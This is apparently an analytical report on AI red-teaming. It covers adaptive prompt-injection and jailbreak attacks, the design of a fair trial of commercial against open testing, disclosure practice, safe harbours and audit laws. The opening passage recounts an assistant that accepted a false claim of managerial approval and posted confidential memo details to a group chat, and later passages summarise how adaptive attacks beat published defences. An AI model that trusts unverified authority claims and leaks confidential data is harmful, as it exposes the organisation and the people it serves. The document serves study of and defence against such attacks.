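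The assistant refused the first request because the memo was for management only. It also rejected two softer versions but kept asking for clearance. Promptfoo's fourth message said that a project lead had approved the request. The assistant accepted this without checking and said the only obstacle was that it couldn't find the other agent. After the fifth message explained how to make contact, the assistant contacted the other agent without passing on its earlier doubts, then posted all three confidential details in the group chat.

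With a fixed list containing only the opening request, testers would have recorded a refusal and moved on. The list could also have included the false approval, but whoever wrote it would have had to guess what this particular assistant would ask for.

Adapting doesn't always work. In the other run, Promptfoo tried to get a coding agent to publish a secret key. It got the agent to use the key in a harmless login test, then used the error message as a pretext for requesting more details. After ten messages, the agent still hadn't revealed the key. With one run per target, either result could have been luck.

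Stronger evidence comes from CAISI's AgentDojo experiment, in which attacks written for one model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences. Their success rates were above 90% against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

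Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that this was still true in November 2026. Their automated attacker reliably got models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust in Gray Swan's tests. All the targets became easier to break when the attacker used a more capable model. However, the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might more firmly resist an instruction to steal. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, so the results are better evidence about the models than about Google's finished products.

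They also suggest that human red teaming may be nearing saturation, but their evidence doesn't really show this. It comes from replaying, unchanged, attacks that people had written against other models. Finding out whether people can still break the newest models requires letting them try, as the new bug bounty does.

### Open against closed

This leaves very little evidence on the comparison a buyer cares about. Kurakin and colleagues report that Siren, an open-source attacker from Meta, rarely succeeded even against older models. They call it the only adaptive attacker for prompt injection that others can rerun, since most research groups withhold their code. But they were comparing it with their own, much more elaborate attacker, and results from one tool don't show that open tools are weak in general. Promptfoo is also open and adaptive, and it succeeded in one of the two GreyZone runs,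 although it did so by talking to the agent rather than hiding instructions in data.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* complained more broadly in 2025 that open red-teaming tools are often research code that isn't regularly maintained or designed for large systems. This suggests more work for the user, but it doesn't show how much the tools find.

Secrecy keeps a commercial team's prompts out of developers' training, but an open tool that writes new prompts for each target has much the same advantage. A vendor that sends every client the same private prompts loses some of that advantage each time, because clients can pass them on to the developers of their models. Based on the evidence so far, buyers have better reason to ask whether a tester adapts to each target than whether its method is private.

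Staff and tools also move between the two sides. Dreadnode has adapted some of PyRIT's prompt transformations for its own library, and Dheekonda helped write both Microsoft's paper and Dreadnode's. A trial comparing open-source with commercial testing might therefore involve similar people using partly the same code.

### A trial that would answer the question

A fair trial would need more than two groups, because a commercial team differs from a company with a free scanner in both its people and its tools. Four would be enough to separate these:

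| Group | Testers | Tools | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial teams | Anything they normally use | The service as sold |
| 2 | Commercial teams of similar experience | Open tools only | Difference from group 1: the value of private tools |
| 3 | Independent testers of similar experience | Open tools only | Difference from group 2: the value of the firm's people and procedures |
| 4 | Ordinary software developers | A free scanner with its default settings | Difference from group 3: the value of expertise |

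Each group should include several teams, since Gray Swan's results show how much a single talented tester can achieve. With only one team per group, the trial would compare those teams and provide little evidence about the approaches.

The targets should be realistic applications that no team has seen before, and every team should attack an identical copy. GreyZone is a good model for this, including its procedures for restoring the starting state after an attack. Its scenarios are now public, so a vendor could practise on them, and the organisers would have to build new ones. They could plant some weaknesses in these so that they know at least part of what there is to find.

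Every team should get the same documents, test accounts and permitted routes of attack. In the first Gray Swan competition, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. A team that could plant documents would therefore look far better than an equally skilled team that could only chat.

Equal time is harder to define, because a script can send thousands of requests while a consultant takes an hour to read the system's documentation. The trial could give all teams the same number of working days and the same cap on requests, and record what each spent on staff, licences and computing. Readers could then see which approach found more per day and which found more per dollar, as these may not be the same.

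Judges should check each finding against the application's records without knowing which team submitted it. They should merge findings that have the same cause, because 50 differently worded attacks that exploit one missing permission check count as one weakness. The main result would be the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses at each level of severity. The trial should also report how many findings the judges rejected, because a team that submits 300 false alarms creates a lot of work for its client.

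The overlap between teams' findings would help estimate how many weaknesses they all missed. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with ten in common. The first team found ten of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

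Ten applications would hardly be enough. If commercial and open teams were equally good and never tied, the commercial side would still win on at least eight of ten applications 5.5% of the time, but on at least 16 of 20 only 0.6% of the time. The organisers should therefore choose the number of targets and the main measure before the trial starts, and publish the result whichever side wins. The funder should sell neither tests nor the models under attack.

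Zhou and colleagues plan to run more tools on GreyZone and have set up a public leaderboard. The results should show which software finds more under equal conditions, provided they repeat the runs and vary the models. To include consultants, someone would have to pay several firms for weeks of work on systems that no client needs tested, which may be why nobody has done it.

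## Why are some methods and findings kept private, and what can be shown instead?

A trial like this would need testers to hand over prompts and transcripts that they normally keep private. They keep this material private for four main reasons: published attacks can help attackers, developers can train their models on published prompts, clients' systems and data are confidential, and methods are trade secrets. Each reason justifies withholding some material, but usually less than testers withhold.

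### Attacks that could help attackers

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, partly to get help with designing explosives. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release. Both worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Anyone who posts one on social media gives it to criminals before the developer can block it.

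The strongest argument against keeping universal jailbreaks private is that capable attackers can find them anyway. One study found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Secrecy may not slow skilled attackers much, and it prevents customers and other developers from learning that the safeguards are weak. But publishing the prompts would greatly help people who lack the skill or patience to build their own.

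The reply therefore applies to only some parts of a test. A tester can usually publish the general technique, the number of attempts, the rule for judging responses and the success rate without giving an unskilled attacker anything to paste into a chat window. Complete prompts and model responses about chemical weapons could give that attacker usable material, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep those confidential.

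### Delayed publication

Software security handles dangerous findings through a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, waits for an agreed period and then publishes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual wait. The deadline stops the vendor from burying the report. If several vendors have the same flaw, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has accepted reports since 1988, can work with all of them on fixes and then publish an advisory.

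This system assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw. David C argued that prompt injection may never be completely fixable. Google gives a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides could be right, since blocking a class of attacks doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

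If nobody can repair a flaw, an embargo that lasts until the repair never ends. A fixed deadline still makes sense, but when it passes, the tester should publish what helps users protect themselves. For the CV assistant, this could be a description of the technique, how often it worked, and the advice to have a person read every recommended CV. The exact wording of the attack could stay private.

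Coordinated disclosure also fits AI poorly because one jailbreak may work on many models. Software vendors often share faulty code too, but they can look up which products contain it, whereas someone has to try a jailbreak on each model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed reporting systems and found that organisations don't pass on the reports they receive by default, so the finder has to notify every developer separately. If one developer is slow, either everyone's users wait longer for the information or that developer's users face a published attack. Developers of open-weight models can release a safer version, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

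### Public rules with held-out prompts

Developers can train on published prompts, and the replayed Gray Swan attacks suggest how quickly prompts can lose their value. Keeping prompts secret helps protect against this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of Chu and colleagues' supposedly harmful prompts broke no rule, which they could not have shown without access to the prompts.

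MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the chatbot safety benchmark AILuminate, tries to combine the benefits of openness and secrecy. It publishes the categories of harm and the standard for judging replies, and provides practice prompts, but it keeps the prompts for the official test hidden. Readers can judge whether the rules are sensible and whether the practice prompts fit them. They have to trust that the hidden prompts are equally good and that MLCommons's automatic judge scores replies correctly.

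Comparing results on the practice and hidden prompts can also reveal whether a chatbot was tuned to the test. Suppose it fails on 2% of the practice prompts and 9% of the hidden ones. If the sets are equally difficult, its developer has probably trained it on the practice prompts or very similar ones. A benchmark that used only public prompts would have reported 2%. However, the first full version of AILuminate, from December 2024, used single prompts, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle an attacker who adapts over many turns.

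When a tester sends a hidden prompt to a hosted model, the developer's servers receive it, so the tester has to rely on the developer not to train on it. An organisation can deal with this by replacing its prompts regularly and publishing the old ones. Outsiders could then check earlier results prompt by prompt without the organisation revealing the prompts still in use.

### Confidential systems and trade secrets

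Full transcripts can expose a client's secrets and, with the CV assistant, job applicants who never agreed to appear in a research dataset. That is a good reason to remove details, but not to suppress the whole finding. The red team could reproduce the weakness in a demonstration system with invented applicants and publish that. It could also publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the judge's error rates without naming the client.

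Removing a client's name doesn't always hide its identity, because only one company may have a product like the one described. It is reasonable for a client to want to read the text before publication, but less reasonable for it to hold back a weakness in a model that hundreds of other companies use.

Trade secrets are the weakest of the four reasons. A vendor that has spent years building a library of attacks would lose an advantage if competitors could copy it. But readers can judge a result without the library if they know how many attempts the vendor made, what it counted as a success and how often its judge was wrong. It is hard to see how a competitor could profit from these details. A company can also charge for the work around an open method. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for developers, recommends the free Promptfoo program alongside a managed service for businesses that need more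 coordination, review and reporting.

Some secrecy goes further than any of the four reasons explains. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters and reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it. They also can't publish the test questions, and Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

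A jailbreak that one company has fixed might still work on another company's model, which is a reason to warn that company before publishing but hardly a reason for permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that agreements requiring such silence protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They also suspect that some developers fear lawsuits, because a record that they knew of a risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Either fear of liability or an overworked safety team might explain this.

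### Full evidence for an auditor

An auditor with full access can check a result against the complete transcripts without making anything public. Everyone else learns only the auditor's conclusion and has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is harder if the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

Private review can also leave a public dispute unresolved. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the jailbreak report and its evidence with the government and partners including Amazon, then announced that the technique hadn't unlocked any unusual capabilities. In its tests, many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried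 could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability.

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right test, since a jailbreak matters less if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from this result, and an outsider would need the exact inputs to repeat the comparison. The dispute also depended on how serious the jailbreak was, and developers and governments had no common scale for judging that. Anthropic has since proposed a framework for rating how severe jailbreaks are and invited criticism of it. A shared scale wouldn't settle who is right, but it would let testers and developers argue about the same question.

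### Standard flaw reports

A flaw report is a structured description of a finding that the tester sends to people who can act on it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for submitting them, belonging to developers, government bodies and public databases. Only three let the reporter remain anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while MITRE's form for ATLAS had 53. Most systems collected the model's name but had no standard fields for its version or how the tester had accessed it, both of which a developer needs to reproduce the problem.

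In 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a remedy. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report template with rules for good-faith testing, legal and technical protection for testers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass reports to all affected companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Longpre, who worked on the proposal, said that testers otherwise tend either to email the developer and never hear of the flaw again, or to shame the company on social media.

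Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, a free system that turns one set of answers into a report for several recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July 2026 and describe it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They say that notifying a dozen organisations one by one could take a day or more. FLARE-AI has six required fields and shows up to 30, depending on the answers. At launch, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and developers did not have to act on the reports they received. Reporters can download their report and send it to other organisations themselves.

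These intermediate arrangements let different people check different things:

| Arrangement | What the public can check | Who can check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Whatever the tester publishes after the deadline | The developers that the tester notified, from the start |
| Public rules, held-out prompts | The rules and the sample prompts | The organisation that runs the test |
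| Full evidence for an auditor | The auditor's conclusion and stated method | The auditor |
| Standard flaw report | The entry in a public database, if there is one | Everyone who received the report |

The arrangements also work well together. For example, a tester could send a full flaw report to every affected developer, have an auditor confirm the success rate from the transcripts, and publish the technique and the confirmed rate after 90 days.

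### What independent testers may do

Testers also need permission to run the test, and they are safest with their own systems. OpenAI's red-teaming service accepts only code and other assets that the customer owns or has express permission to test. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on systems that the tester owns or has permission to test, or within an authorised bug-bounty programme. This exception is about attacking computer systems and doesn't clearly cover jailbreaking Claude. The model developer's policy therefore probably still applies if testers hired for the CV assistant try to get weapons instructions out of the underlying model.

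People who attack a hosted model without an invitation have much less protection, because of restrictive terms of service and account suspensions. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney. One artist repeatedly lost access while studying whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing works.

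These cases came from the researchers' own experience and from colleagues, so they don't show how common suspensions were. Fear of suspension can still affect research. Some testers chose less offensive or dangerous subjects, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many preferred models such as Llama, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account, though the model's licence still applied.

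Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for developers:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer promises not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under US computer-crime law and waives the terms of service that would forbid it.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, gives reasons for its decisions and offers an appeal.

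Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers. The protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, so malicious use would remain as risky as before. Account suspensions are harder to judge fairly, because a developer has to decide quickly and with little information. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals against suspensions.

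Neither commitment would protect a tester from criminal law. Producing certain images is a crime in some places, even for testing, so testers of image models would need help from legislators. FLARE-AI asks at the start of a report whether child sexual abuse material is involved and, if so, directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

### What companies have adopted

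OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participating companies promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party brings a claim. The US Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith *security* research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

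HackerOne's standard improves on many companies' own policies because the company can't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively. But HackerOne says adopting the standard doesn't change the scope of a client's programme, so a tester still has to find out which of the company's systems the programme includes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has a safe harbour for research on the company's websites and other information systems, but not for adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also decides at its sole discretion who has acted in good faith. It invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail to repeat them, and encourages them to report vulnerabilities to other affected companies, but it doesn't clearly promise that finding a jailbreak was allowed.

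Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open than its biological one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers about it. The programme doesn't pay. They attribute the greater openness to pressure after the government's intervention, which seems plausible given the timing. Another, better reason may be that instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous long after a developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them.

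Other developers offer less. Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack but sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons inside Google's product and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad reply. They also list Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among companies whose disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks.

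### Laws that require evidence

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must include a detailed description of how they tested, whether internally or with outsiders. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish it.

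Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, safeguards and evaluations, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If a signatory gives outside evaluators access, it may normally delay their publication of findings by no more than 30 business days under the Code.

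On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires some AI developers to undergo independent audits. California's and New York's frontier AI laws have no such requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill is formally called, requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

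The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties, such as following its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. If the plan requires an outside red-team test before every release, the auditor can ask for proof that the tests took place and compare the results with the published summary. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any attacks.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor can still spot-check transcripts, although counting the successes again across thousands of them would be slow.

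Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but normally has to describe and justify what it removed. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but this rule doesn't expressly cover test transcripts.

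| Rule | Public | Regulator | Auditor or outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adversarial testing | No required publication | Documentation on request | No general right to see the evidence |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary | A report on each model | Access for evaluators, under the Code's conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summary and redacted audit report | Redacted audit report | All materials reasonably necessary |

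Illinois also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that exaggerates how well its model resists requests for biological weapons could therefore face legal trouble even if no outsider can repeat its tests.

These duties apply to the developers of large models and concern severe risks. They don't require a company that hires a red team to test its customer chatbot to keep the transcripts or show them to anyone. Customers who want that evidence have to ask for it in their contracts with the company.
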